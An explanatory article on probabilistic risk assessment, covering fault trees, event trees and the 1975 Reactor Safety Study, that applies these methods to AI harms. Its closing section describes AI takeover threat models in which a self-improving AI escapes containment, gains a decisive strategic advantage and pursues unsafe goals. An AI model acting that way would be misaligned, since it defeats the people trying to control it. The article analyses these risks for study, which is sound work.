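# Probabilistic models that trace catastrophic AI harms back to their causes

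## How a harm is traced back to its causes and given a probability

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) estimates how likely and how severe accidents are by modelling the sequences of events that lead to them. Engineers developed it for missiles, spacecraft and nuclear reactors, whose worst failures are so rare that nobody can estimate their probability by counting past cases. Over the past decade, a small group of researchers has applied the same methods to artificial intelligence (AI). They study catastrophic harms in which an AI system plays some part, such as a cyberattack that costs billions of dollars or a system that escapes its operators' control.

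Many of these models use backward reasoning. The analyst first defines a harm precisely, for example "more than 50 deaths from one incident", and calls it the top event. The analyst then works back to the conditions needed for the harm, then to the conditions behind those, and ends at decisions that somebody could take differently, such as whether a developer withholds a model, a regulator requires a test, or a hospital patches its computers. A decision that changes the probability of some event along the way is a policy lever, and a main purpose of the analysis is to find out how much each lever changes the probability of the top event.

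### What the word "risk" covers

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reduced risk analysis to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it happens? Each answer gives a triplet of a scenario s, its probability p and its consequence x, in deaths or dollars or whatever unit the decision calls for. The risk of a course of action is then the whole set of triplets:

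R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …, (s_N, p_N, x_N)}

Kaplan and Garrick thought it misleading to define risk as probability times consequence, as people often do. A 1 in 100 chance of 10 deaths and a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of 100,000 deaths both give 0.1 expected deaths, yet hardly anyone would treat them as the same problem. Kaplan and Garrick preferred a curve that shows, for each amount of harm, the chance of at least that much. It is built by sorting the scenarios by severity and adding up their probabilities, starting from the worst. A top event such as "more than 50 deaths" corresponds to a single point on this curve, so its probability describes only part of the risk.

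Kaplan and Garrick also distinguish frequency from probability. A frequency is the outcome of repeated trials, such as the share of pumps that fail in a year, while a probability measures a state of knowledge. They illustrated the probability scale with a lottery basket containing coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. Someone who gives an event a probability of 0.632 is exactly as confident of it as of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower. On this view, probability is the appropriate way to describe situations where data is scarce. Many of the numbers in a model of AI catastrophe are probabilities in this sense. Kaplan and Garrick added that two rational people with the same evidence must arrive at the same figure, a standard that is hard for specialists to meet because they seldom have the same evidence.

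They also separated risk from hazard. A hazard is a source of danger, and the risk depends on how likely that source is to do damage. The ocean is a hazard, and crossing it is much riskier in a rowboat than in a liner. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to AI and puts a causal pathway between the hazard and the harm. For example, an AI model that can write working attack code is a hazard. The pathway is the series of steps in which somebody obtains the model, aims it at a target and gets past the defences. The harm is the hospital's lost week and the injuries to its patients.

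According to Touzet and colleagues, most published estimates stop at the hazard because they largely measure what a model can do. A score on a test of dangerous skills is an input to a risk model, but it does not measure the likelihood or amount of harm, however precise the test is. Estimating those requires a separate model of the rest of the pathway from hazard to harm.

### Building a fault tree

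The main tool for working backwards from a harm is the fault tree, a diagram that breaks a top event into the combinations of lower events that would cause it. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) sets out the procedure for NASA. It updates the *Fault Tree Handbook (NUREG-0492)*, which Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981) wrote for the US nuclear regulator.

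The analysis depends on how the top event is defined, and analysts often get this wrong, usually because they never checked the definition with the person who has to make the decision. One of the manual's examples shows how much the wording matters. A pipe runs from a source through two valves to a tank. If the top event is "no water arrives", any one of three failures is enough to cause it: the source runs dry, the first valve blocks or the second valve blocks. If the top event is "water arrives when it should not", the source must deliver water *and* both valves must let it through. For AI, the top event should be specific enough that people can check whether it happened, such as "a single cyberattack within one year causes more than $1 billion in damage" rather than "a model contributes to serious cyber harm".

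Next the analyst looks only for the immediate causes of the top event, the ones that are necessary and sufficient for it. Stamatelatos and colleagues call this thinking "myopically". For example, when no water comes out of a tap, the immediate causes are that the tap is plugged or that no water is reaching it. The root cause may be a burst main down the road, but the analyst works back to it one step at a time to avoid missing the causes in between.

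Gates join the causes to the event above them. Under an AND gate, the upper event happens only if all the lower events happen. Under an OR gate, one lower event is enough, though several may occur together. If the lower events are independent, meaning that the occurrence of one does not change the probability of another, the arithmetic is short:

AND: P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

OR: P = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

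The OR formula follows from the fact that the upper event does not happen when none of its causes happens. Adding the probabilities would double-count the cases in which two causes occur together.

The analyst repeats the step for each cause. The manual's rule is to stop at the level with the best evidence on probabilities. Going deeper is justified when a decision concerns some finer part, or when an event may share a cause with another event in the tree. Engineers draw a circle around an event that needs no further development and a diamond around one they leave undeveloped because it matters little or because they lack information. By that convention, many end points in AI models would be diamonds.

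### An example with invented numbers

All numbers in the following example tree are invented and describe no real system or attacker. The top event is a harm within one year that requires an attempt, a usable AI model (one that will help the attacker) and a failure of outside defences. The attacker can get a usable model by bypassing the safeguards on a commercial one or by finding one without safeguards, such as a model that anyone can download and run without a developer's filters.

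```
Harm (AND)
├── Someone makes an attempt: 0.2
├── The attacker has a usable model (OR)
│   ├── by bypassing safeguards: 0.1
│   └── from an unsafeguarded source: 0.3
└── Outside defences fail: 0.05
```

The calculation starts at the middle gate. The attacker has no usable model with probability 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, so the probability of having one is 1 − 0.63 = 0.37. The top gate then gives 0.2 × 0.37 × 0.05 = 0.0037, or a little under 4 in 1,000.

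That figure is less useful than what happens to it when one input changes:

| Change to one input | Usable model | Harm | Effect on the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 0.0037 | |
| Halve the chance of a bypass | 0.335 | 0.00335 | down 9.5% |
| Halve the chance of an unsafeguarded source | 0.235 | 0.00235 | down 36.5% |
| Halve the chance of an attempt | 0.37 | 0.00185 | down 50% |
| Halve the chance that defences fail | 0.37 | 0.00185 | down 50% |
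| Remove all safeguards, so that a bypass is certain | 1 | 0.01 | up 170% |

If a developer halves the chance that its safeguards are bypassed, the total probability of harm falls by less than a tenth, because the unsafeguarded source is still available. Even perfect safeguards would lower the total only to 0.003. The safeguards still matter, since the harm would be almost three times as likely without them. The effect of reducing one probability also depends on the others. If the unsafeguarded source disappeared, the total would drop to 0.001, and halving the chance of a bypass would then halve the total.

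A minimal cut set is a set of lower events that together suffice for the top event, with every event in the set needed. This tree has two. One contains the attempt, the bypass and the failure of defences, and has probability 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.001. The other replaces the bypass with the unsafeguarded source and has probability 0.003. Analysts usually add up the cut sets to approximate the probability of the top event, which here gives 0.004 instead of 0.0037. The sum is 0.0003 too high because it counts twice the case in which the attacker has both routes open. This error is negligible when all the probabilities are small, as they are for most hardware, but here it is 8% because the unsafeguarded source has a probability of 0.3.

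Cut sets are informative even before probabilities are assigned. If a set has only one member, that event is a weak point, because it brings about the harm on its own. It is also useful to find sets of events whose prevention guarantees that the top event will not happen. In the example, preventing every attempt is enough, and so is making sure that the defences hold, but closing off the model requires closing both routes. Stamatelatos and colleagues report that in large engineering trees, often only 10% to 20% of the basic events contribute significantly to the top event, so the ranking shows where spending would help and where it would be wasted.

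### When one event makes another more likely

Both gate formulas assume independence, and this is where a careful-looking calculation can go badly wrong. The general rule for two events under an AND gate is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

and the last term equals P(B) only if A has no bearing on B. Suppose, in the invented example, that outside defences fail with probability 0.15 once the attacker has a usable model, because the model also helps to get round them. The total becomes 0.2 × 0.37 × 0.15 = 0.0111, three times the earlier figure. An analyst who took 0.05 from records of attacks without AI would be out by that factor without having made a single slip in the multiplication.

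Engineers call the same problem common-cause failure, and wrongly assuming independence can produce a far larger error there. The NASA manual gives an example of three redundant components, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, in a system that fails only if all three do. If they fail independently, the probability that the system fails is 1 in 1,000,000,000. If 1% of failures instead come from a cause all three share, such as a manufacturing flaw that inspectors missed, the probability rises to about 1 in 100,000, ten thousand times as high. Analysts can make the same mistake about an AI system with several layers of protection if all the layers share a weakness. Touzet and colleagues find that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to neglect such dependence.

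Feedback is even harder to model. If systems A and B affect each other, the analyst has to break the loop by hand, because a fault tree in which an event causes itself has no solution. This is acceptable for a controller and an engine, but it works less well for attackers and defenders who respond to each other over months. A fault tree can represent them only at a single point in time.

### Event trees, bow-ties and Bayesian networks

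An event tree instead starts from an initiating event and branches forward at each later step, according to whether that step succeeds or fails. Each branch has a probability conditional on everything before it, so the tree can represent dependence between steps. In the original version of the invented example, an attempt has three possible outcomes. The attacker fails to get a usable model (0.63), gets one but the defences hold (0.3515), or gets one and causes the harm (0.0185). Multiplying 0.0185 by the 0.2 probability of an attempt again gives 0.0037.

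The fault tree left out the second of those outcomes, a thwarted attack with a usable model. Its probability is about 0.07, some 19 times that of the harm itself. Such near misses are common enough to observe, at least in principle, so an analyst can check a probabilistic model against them long before there is any data on the catastrophe.

Engineers normally use the two diagrams together. The event tree lays out the accident sequences, and a fault tree gives the probability of each complicated branch. An analysis of a machine like the Space Shuttle can include tens of thousands of sequences and hundreds of fault trees.

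A bow-tie diagram puts one undesired event in the middle, with its causes on one side and its consequences on the other. Preventive controls go on the cause side and reactive controls on the consequence side. The diagram is easier to draw than a full tree and makes a missing control easy to spot.

Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, recommend the bow-tie to companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. It is one of ten techniques they selected from other safety-critical industries. Another is the fishbone method, the simplest form of backward reasoning, in which analysts draw the risk and repeatedly ask "why?" or "how might that occur?" Koessler and Schuett did not select fault trees or event trees. They thought that on their own these may be too simplistic for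 catastrophic AI risk, which involves economic, political and social forces and their interactions as well as failing parts, but that variations could be very useful. The objection is fair for a diagram of components and less so for one whose events are human decisions. A fault tree can include both, though the probabilities for component failures will be much more reliable.

A Bayesian network is a graph of variables without loops, in which each variable has a probability table that depends on its direct causes. A variable can have more than two states, so an attacker can be a novice, a criminal group or a government, whereas an event in a fault tree either happens or does not. The graph does not have to be a tree, because one variable can influence several others. If the attacker's skill affects both the chance of obtaining a model and the chance of beating the defences, two arrows from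 "skill" represent the dependence between these events, which simply multiplying their separate probabilities would miss.

Evidence about one variable in the network can change the probabilities of both its causes and its effects. If the harm in the invented example has occurred, the probability that an unsafeguarded source was available to the attacker rises from 0.3 to 0.3 ÷ 0.37, or 0.81, and the probability of a successful bypass rises from 0.1 to 0.27. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed further tools that distinguish observing a variable's value from deliberately setting it, as a policy lever does.

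A drawback of this method is the size of its probability tables. A yes-or-no variable with five yes-or-no causes needs 32 probabilities, one for each combination of causes. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) lists the method's limits, which include the computation required, the number of parameters and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated estimates from specialists. This method can't represent loops either.

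### Where the numbers come from

Analysts use records when they exist, and otherwise usually rely on expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining and combining probability estimates from specialists. In the Delphi technique, which Koessler and Schuett strongly recommend, experts give their forecasts separately, often anonymously, and can revise them after seeing what the others said. Anonymity keeps a senior expert's opinion from deciding the result. Analysts want the experts to be calibrated, meaning that about one in ten of the events to which a person assigns 10% should happen. Nobody can check this directly for events that have never happened.

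Breaking the problem into steps helps because an expert in network defence can judge the steps that involve network defence without having to judge how likely the whole catastrophe is. The resulting estimates are still guesses. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, prefer broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, to single figures when the events are new or very rare.

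Monte Carlo simulation is the standard way to carry uncertainty in the inputs through to the result. A computer draws a random value for each uncertain input from the range the experts gave, calculates the probability of the top event, and repeats this thousands of times to produce a distribution. In the example, if the chance that defences fail could be anywhere between 0.01 and 0.09, the total probability lies between 0.00074 and 0.00666, a ninefold range caused by uncertainty in just one of the four inputs. Cybersecurity analysts already use this approach in the FAIR method (Factor Analysis of Information Risk), which estimates separate distributions for how often threats occur, how vulnerable the target is and how large the losses are, and combines them by simulation.

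A wide distribution can still be wrong. If the true inputs tend to be high together but the computer draws them independently, the spread will be too narrow. Taking more draws also can't make up for a branch missing from the tree.

### What starting from the harm gains and misses

A fault tree is useful for decisions because it includes only events that contribute to the top event. For any proposed measure, an analyst can identify the event it affects and calculate how much the top event's probability changes. Starting from failure also takes less work, because people agree more readily on what counts as failure than on what counts as success, and there are usually fewer ways to fail than to succeed. For the Minuteman missile, analysts drew just three fault trees, for an inadvertent programmed launch, an accidental ignition of the motor and a faulty launch. Stamatelatos and colleagues write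 that these gave a complete overview of a complex system.

A fault tree is useful for more than its final probability, and the NASA manual ranks its qualitative results equal in importance to its quantitative ones. Early in the Apollo programme, NASA calculated the probability of getting astronauts to the Moon and back. The result was unacceptably low, and it discouraged NASA from using quantitative risk analysis until after the Challenger accident of 1986. For AI, where so many inputs are judgements, the tree's structure is probably more reliable than its numbers. Analysts can agree that a second route to a usable model exists even if they disagree about whether its probability is 0.3 or 0.1.

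The probability of a harm is also not enough to decide what to do about it. Kaplan and Garrick argued that no risk is acceptable in isolation, because people accept an option together with its costs, benefits and risks. They might tolerate a probability of 0.0037 if the only alternative were worse, but not if a cheap measure would halve it.

The weakness of the approach is the choice of top event. A fault tree includes only the contributors to its top event that the analyst considers realistic. A tree for incidents with more than 50 deaths leaves out a thousand incidents with five deaths each. It also leaves out any kind of catastrophe that nobody thought to include, and Jackson and colleagues point out that classical PRA assumes analysts can broadly identify in advance how a system might fail. That assumption is reasonable for a pump, but Wisakanto and colleagues doubt that it holds for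 AI systems, which can find ways of meeting their objectives that their designers never anticipated.

In response to critics concerned about scenarios left off the list, Kaplan and Garrick proposed adding a category called "other" and giving it a probability like the rest. They argued that there is always some evidence for estimating this probability, namely that nothing in the category has happened yet. For reactors of a settled design, each year without such an event is some evidence that the probability is low. For AI the argument is much weaker, because last year's record comes from different systems than the ones in use this year.

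Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) treat this gap as the central limitation of current risk analysis for the most advanced AI. They argue that analysts cannot list all the possible catastrophes that they might assign probabilities to, and that inferring future risks only from past experience makes the problem worse. They propose systematically generating and refining catastrophic scenarios, and having underwriters, the people who price insurance, estimate the likelihood and damage of each. Safety engineers have long divided the work in a similar way. Stamatelatos and colleagues advise running forward analyses alongside fault trees, because starting from causes can reveal harms that nobody had chosen to look for.

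## The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 and its use by nuclear regulators

The *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400, was the first full-scale probabilistic risk assessment, and it covered American nuclear power plants. About 60 scientists and engineers worked on it for three years, at a cost of about $4 million. They started under the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and finished under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which replaced the AEC as regulator. Jackson and colleagues draw on this study more directly than on any other example in their work on AI.

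### Why regulators turned to probabilities

Until the late 1960s the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) judged reactors mostly without calculating probabilities. A designer drew up a list of credible accidents, such as the rupture of a large cooling pipe, and showed that the plant could withstand each one. If the safety systems failed anyway, the containment, a thick and nearly airtight building around the reactor, would keep the radioactivity in.

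In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that a reactor accident in which the containment also failed would cause 3,400 deaths and $7 billion of property damage. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) could only poll experts on the probability of such an accident. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, reports that some refused to give a number because doing so would suggest that such a number could exist. A 1965 update estimated much worse consequences because reactors had grown. The AEC hired a contractor to estimate their probability, and the results of the contractor's two methods differed by a factor of at least 200,000. The AEC did not publish the update.

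In 1966, reviewers of planned reactors in Illinois and New York realised that in plants this large a melted core might burn through its steel vessel and breach the containment. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes how this changed the argument for nuclear safety. The AEC could no longer claim that even the worst accident would harm nobody outside the plant, so it had to argue that such an accident was very unlikely. It relied on emergency cooling systems to keep the likelihood low, but had no sound way to calculate what that likelihood was.

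In a 1969 dispute, General Electric put the chance that a reactor would fail to shut down in an emergency at less than 1 in 400 trillion, while AEC staff thought 1 in 1,000 was reasonable. A consultant also estimated about 1 in 1,000, after allowing for single causes that could disable several components at once, such as a manufacturing defect that had already disabled the shutdown relays of a West German reactor.

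The AEC had to act after Senator Mike Gravel asked for the unpublished update, a federal court ordered the agency to consider a wider range of hazards, and a congressional committee pressed for a new study. In 1972 the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead it. Several of the agency's leaders hoped he would reassure the public. One commissioner had the team add a comparison between reactors and everyday dangers, which later became the most criticised part of the report.

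### One accident, from power cut to release

Rasmussen's team studied two plants in detail, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. According to Wellock, their main innovation was to combine event trees and fault trees in a single method. Pumps, valves and pipes had failure records but whole safety systems did not, so the team could use fault trees to calculate the probability that a system would fail from data on its parts.

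One of the sequences for Surry starts when the plant loses power from the electricity grid. The reactor shuts down, but its fuel goes on producing heat, and the normal system for removing that heat needs the grid. An auxiliary system then has to feed water to the steam generators. If it fails and the grid does not come back within about an hour, the core melts. The NRC study gives these figures:

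| Step | Probability of the step | Running total per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| The plant loses grid power | 0.2 a year | 0.2 |
| The auxiliary water system fails | 0.00015 | 0.00003 |
| The grid stays down for about an hour, and the core melts | 0.2 | 0.000006 |
| Power returns too late for the containment's safety systems | about 0.5 | 0.000003 |
| Pressure ruptures the containment | about 0.6 | about 0.000002 |

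The result is about two large releases of radioactivity per million reactor-years, where a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year. Nobody could have measured that rate directly, but the figures in the first and third rows came from experience with power cuts.

The second row shows why the fault trees were necessary. With grid power available, the auxiliary system fails 0.00004 of the time. Without the grid, it depends partly on diesel generators. At Surry, two reactors shared one of these generators, which could serve only one reactor at a time. An analyst who treated the loss of grid power and the failure of the auxiliary system as independent, and so used 0.00004, would have put the chance of a core melt at about a quarter of the team's figure.

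The team then combined each type of release with weather records and census data, which gave 140,000 combinations. They estimated a 1 in 3 million chance per year that an accident at a given plant would kill ten or more people within about a year of exposure. The chance of 1,000 or more such deaths was 1 in 100 million per year.

### The importance of small failures

Regulators had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large cooling pipe. The team found that smaller breaks mattered more, as their estimates for Surry show:

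| Size of the break | Breaks per million reactor-years | Core melts per million reactor-years |
|---|---|---|
| Over 6 inches | 100 | 3 |
| 2 to 6 inches | 300 | 6 |
| ½ to 2 inches | 1,000 | 20 |

The smallest pipe breaks were ten times as frequent as the largest, and the emergency cooling needed for them was not much more reliable, so they led to nearly seven times as many core melts. At Peach Bottom, pipe breaks hardly contributed to core melts. The main danger there was that the systems that remove leftover heat might fail after an ordinary shutdown, which happened about ten times a year.

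Human error was important too. After a large break, for example, an operator had to realign the cooling system by hand once the first supply of water had been injected. The probability that this later phase of cooling would fail depended largely on how likely the operator was to make a mistake.

Some of the risks the study found had cheap remedies. At Surry, two valves in series separated the high-pressure reactor system from pipes designed for about a quarter of that pressure. One valve could fail open without anyone noticing. If the second then ruptured, the low-pressure pipes would almost certainly burst and release radioactivity outside the containment. The team estimated the probability of this at 4 in a million per reactor-year, enough to dominate the chance of a large release. Testing each valve every month would cut that probability by a factor of about 20.

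The Reactor Safety Study estimated the probability of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year for both designs together. Many people in the field had assumed about 1 in a million. The study also found that most core melts would do little harm outside the plant, so accidents looked more likely and less deadly than either side of the nuclear debate had supposed.

### Criticism, withdrawal and Three Mile Island

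The executive summary drew the heaviest criticism. It compared reactors with air crashes, fires and meteorites, and estimated that 100 reactors were as likely as meteorites to cause an accident killing 1,000 or more people. The air-crash figures came from good records, while the reactor figures came from long chains of estimates. The charts also counted only early deaths. The summary gave delayed cancers separately. For an accident with a probability of 1 in a million per reactor-year, it estimated 170 such cancers a year, most of them occurring over a few decades.

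In 1977 the NRC appointed seven experts under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In their September 1978 report, they endorsed the method and praised the fault trees, but found that Rasmussen's team had greatly understated the uncertainty in its probabilities, which the study's summary gave as a factor of five either way. According to Bartel, the reviewers thought the evacuation model too optimistic and the treatment of fires, earthquakes and human error inadequate. Rasmussen's team had also considered only accidents at full power and generalised from two plants to a hundred.

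The earthquake estimate shows how much some of the numbers depended on judgement. A core melt generally required two safety systems to fail, and each had a 0.001 probability of failing in an earthquake of the size the plant was designed to withstand. The probability that both would fail was 1 in a million if the failures were independent and 1 in 1,000 if one always accompanied the other. With no data to choose between these, the team took their geometric mean, about 3 in 100,000, and attached an uncertainty factor of 30 in each direction. The team was open about not knowing how dependent the failures were, but a reader can learn little about earthquakes from the resulting figure.

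In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew any past endorsement of the study's executive summary and agreed that the peer review had been inadequate. It also warned against uncritical use of the study's absolute risk figures. It did not reject the method, but newspapers reported that it had repudiated the whole study. Interest in probabilistic risk assessment within the agency collapsed.

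Two months later, on 28 March, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The pumps that supplied the steam generators failed, and a relief valve opened as designed but then stuck open, letting cooling water escape. Misled by their instruments, the operators turned off pumps that the reactor needed. Rasmussen's team had recognised the importance of this kind of accident, a small loss of coolant made worse by human error. But they had not identified this particular sequence, and they had studied a different make of reactor. The containment largely held, as the study gave reason to expect.

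One accident could not confirm a probability of 1 in 20,000, but it supported the team's ranking of the dangers. Commissions that investigated the accident called for more risk assessment. Wellock recounts that by 1982 the NRC's chairman considered PRA important to licensing reviews and research priorities. Human error remained in dispute, and the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, later objected that plant risk assessments assumed far fewer mistakes by workers than operating experience showed.

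### From a study to a rule

Regulators could use PRA to estimate how large a risk was, but they still had to decide how much risk to allow. In 1986 the NRC adopted safety goals for this purpose. For people living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of their risk of prompt death from all other accidents. A parallel goal limits the risk of fatal cancer to 0.1% of the risk from all other causes. The Reactor Safety Study gave the average American's chance of dying in any accident as 1 in 1,600 a year, so the first goal would allow a risk of about 1 in 1.6 million a year.

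To check a plant against these goals, an analyst has to trace every accident sequence through to deaths, despite uncertainty about weather and evacuation. The NRC therefore also uses a benchmark for an earlier step, core damage, which should be less likely than 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. It endorsed this figure in 1990 as subsidiary to the safety goals. A fleet of 100 reactors exactly at the benchmark would average one core-damage accident per century.

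In its 1995 policy statement, the NRC called for more use of PRA in all regulatory matters, as far as the methods and data would support it. PRA was to complement the older rules, under which a plant must survive specified accidents and have several independent layers of protection. A 1998 guide explained how plant owners could use risk estimates when asking to change the terms of a licence. Touzet and colleagues found the same mixture of fixed requirements and probabilities in all five industries they compared. This mixture limits the damage from a bad estimate, since a plant must have a containment however low the estimated probability of a core melt.

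Regulators were slow to act even when a finding was clear. Rasmussen's team identified the loss of all electrical power as an important danger in 1975, but the NRC did not issue a rule on it until 1988.

### Predicted and observed accidents

By March 2011 the world's commercial reactors had run for roughly 14,500 reactor-years. Three accidents had melted a large part of a core: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, where an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors. This works out to about one accident per 4,800 reactor-years, or one melted reactor per 2,900. Both rates are well above the Reactor Safety Study's estimate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year and the NRC's later benchmark.

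How strong this evidence is against the predictions depends on whether one counts accidents or melted reactors. If every reactor had met the benchmark exactly, 14,500 reactor-years would produce 1.45 accidents on average, and three or more would happen about 18% of the time. At a rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of three or more falls to about 4%. Five independent meltdowns would have a chance below 2% even at the benchmark, but the three at Fukushima were not independent. A rate per reactor should include all three, but they are evidence of one disaster and leave the true rate very uncertain.

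People also disagree about which reactors to count. Chernobyl had a design unlike any that Rasmussen's team examined, so a comparison with their estimate could leave it out. Including partial meltdowns in early and experimental reactors, such as Fermi 1 in Michigan in 1966, raises the rate. Another approach estimates the rate from precursors, events that took a plant part of the way to core damage, because they are far more common than meltdowns. For mainly Western, second-generation reactors, this approach suggests that the rate of core damage has fallen substantially since Three Mile Island and has recently been close to the rate in PRAs.

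Fukushima also showed that a risk model can leave out an important cause of accidents, which no choice of denominator corrects. Rasmussen's team had considered tidal waves at American coastal plants and judged the risk negligible, because designers had to allow for the largest waves they could expect. Robert Budnitz, a member of the Lewis group, said in 2015 that the study had missed no important accident sequences. That may be true of events inside a plant. The loss of power at Fukushima followed a familiar path, but it was caused by a tsunami, a type of event the team had set aside. The NRC advised caution in its 1990 study of five plants about any core-damage frequency below 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, partly because analysts might have left events out.

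However, the accident record cannot replace PRA, because a worldwide rate of one in several thousand cannot be used to choose which valve to test at a particular plant, such as Surry. Fukushima led the NRC to address whether PRA was still needed now that there was real accident data.

### What reactors had and AI lacks

Reactor analysts worked with parts whose purpose they understood. An engineer can say what a pump is for, what counts as a failure and which systems stop when it fails. Even so, General Electric tried from 1953 to 1964 to build a probabilistic model of reactor accidents and gave up, partly because its statisticians and reactor engineers did not know each other's fields. AI developers face a harder task. Touzet and colleagues point out that developers produce an AI model by fitting billions or trillions of numbers to data, without a complete blueprint of its internal logic,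 so there is no list of parts from which to draw a fault tree.

Records also existed of the kinds of events that could lead to a meltdown. Before 1975, no commercial reactor of the type studied had melted down in about 200 reactor-years of operation, but pumps had failed, power cuts had occurred and maintenance workers had made mistakes. For AI, historical data is scarce even for many of the intermediate steps toward a catastrophe.

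Those records remained useful because designs changed slowly. Even so, Rasmussen's team refused to multiply their figure by 1,000 to predict the risk from the 1,000 reactors that some expected by 2000, because they thought new plants would differ from the old ones. AI systems change faster than reactors did, and developers replace their leading models within months.

A large release of radioactive material was possible only if fuel melted, so the analysts could work backwards from melted fuel and search for every route to it. This physical constraint limited what they could have missed. Jackson and colleagues note that nobody can bound the failures of a general-purpose AI system in this way.

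Finally, most reactor sequences had no adversary. In the power-cut example, the timing of a grid failure does not depend on whether the diesel generator is under repair. But a saboteur might wait for a repair day to cut the power, and the separate failure rates would then be a poor guide to how often the two coincide. Rasmussen's team argued that successful sabotage was unlikely, but they gave no probability for it because no comprehensive method existed for estimating one. Models of AI misuse start with a deliberate act, so their analysts have to estimate this kind of probability.

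## Two early models of AI takeover

In a model of AI takeover, the AI system itself works against the people trying to control it. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) presents a fault tree for such a catastrophe but puts no numbers in it. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) sets out the case for concern as a chain of six premises and gives each a probability. Barrett, Baum and a third researcher later added numbers to part of the fault tree, and other analysts built an interactive version of Carlsmith's chain. People still disagree about how useful such numbers are.

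### The superintelligence fault tree

Barrett and Baum's top event is a major global catastrophe, such as human extinction, caused by an artificial superintelligence. They define a superintelligence as an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. They chose not to define "major global catastrophe" any further, except to say that the mere existence of an AI able to dominate humanity would not count. The top event is therefore much vaguer than "more than 50 deaths from one incident", and two people filling in the tree could be estimating different things.

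The tree covers one kind of route, in which people build a "seed AI" that can improve its own hardware or software, each version creates a more intelligent one, and this "takeoff" ends in superintelligence. An AND gate under the top event means that two things must both happen. The AI must gain what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough technological and other superiority to take over the world, and it must then act unsafely. Each of these requires three conditions, all of which must hold.

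For the AI to gain the advantage:

- Superintelligence through self-improvement is possible.
- People create a seed AI.
- Containment fails.

For it to act unsafely:

- Human attempts to make its goals safe fail.
- The AI does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters the AI from acting unsafely.

Every gate down to this level is an AND gate, so preventing any one of the six conditions would prevent the catastrophe. Lower levels include alternatives, such as a seed AI that either has a new design or copies a whole human brain. Several kinds of new design would suffice, including an AI with roughly human-level general ability and a specialist that is good at AI research but worse than people at most other things. Copying a brain requires researchers to scan it, translate the scan into digital form and run the result.

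Containment means anything that keeps the AI from gaining a decisive advantage. Barrett and Baum divide containment failure into a failure to limthe takeoff and a failure to contain the resulting superintelligence. A takeoff can be too fast for people to intervene or slow enough that they could, and either kind can come from more hardware, faster hardware or better software. Containing the superintelligence fails if its developers never try or if it escapes. The paper joins these two failures with "or" in one sentence and with "and" in the next. Only "and" fits the definition, because an AI that takes off but stays contained has no decisive advantage.

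The branch on safe goals is the least settled. Barrett and Baum sort human attempts to give the AI safe goals into three approaches: proving mathematically before launch that the safety measures are correct, training the AI toward safe goals while it improves, and anything else. Each approach can fail because nobody tries it, the theory is wrong, the implementation has an error, an adversary interferes, or something else happens. Each failure can occur before or during takeoff, which gives 3 × 5 × 2 = 30 end points.

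Barrett and Baum also draw a version of this branch organized by safety measure, but they could not decide which gate to use. Developers might give a seed AI safe goals, make its goals stable, keep it open to later training, or take some other measure. If any one of these four measures is enough for safety, safety fails only when all four fail, so the gate should be AND. If safety requires all four, it fails when any one of them does, so the gate should be OR. Barrett and Baum label the gate "AND/OR?" and suggest giving each possibility a probability.

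The choice of gate matters a great deal. If, for illustration, each measure fails independently with probability 0.5, the branch has a 6% chance of failing with an AND gate and a 94% chance with an OR gate. Better estimates of how likely each measure is to fail would do little to resolve a difference that large.

### Where decisions enter the tree

Barrett and Baum combine the fault tree with influence diagrams. An influence diagram is a Bayesian network with decision nodes added, whose values somebody chooses. An arrow from a decision to an event means that the decision changes the event's probability. They attach five policy levers to the tree:

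| Decision | Events it influences |
|---|---|
| Set up review boards for risky AI research | Creation of each type of seed AI; creation of a superintelligence without containment |
| Enhance human capabilities | Failure to limit a slow takeoff |
| Build confinement into the AI | Escape from containment |
| Use other AIs to enforce limits | Escape from containment |
| Encourage safety research | All 30 ways in which human attempts to make goals safe can fail |

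They draw separate arrows to the lower events because one decision can affect them differently. A review board might find it easier to stop a large project to build a brain-like AI than to stop an AI that emerges from networks already in use. It might also miss secret projects, or have no authority over research in other countries. Some decisions also have side effects elsewhere in the tree. Enhancing people's abilities, for instance, could help them keep up with a slow takeoff, but it could also help them build an unsafe seed AI.

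The published diagrams show no decisions for the other three conditions: whether superintelligence is possible, whether an AI would make its own goals safe, and whether anything could deter it. Barrett and Baum say their selection of decisions is only illustrative, but the gaps are reasonable. A policymaker can't change what is physically possible, and Bostrom argues that nobody could deter an AI with a decisive advantage.

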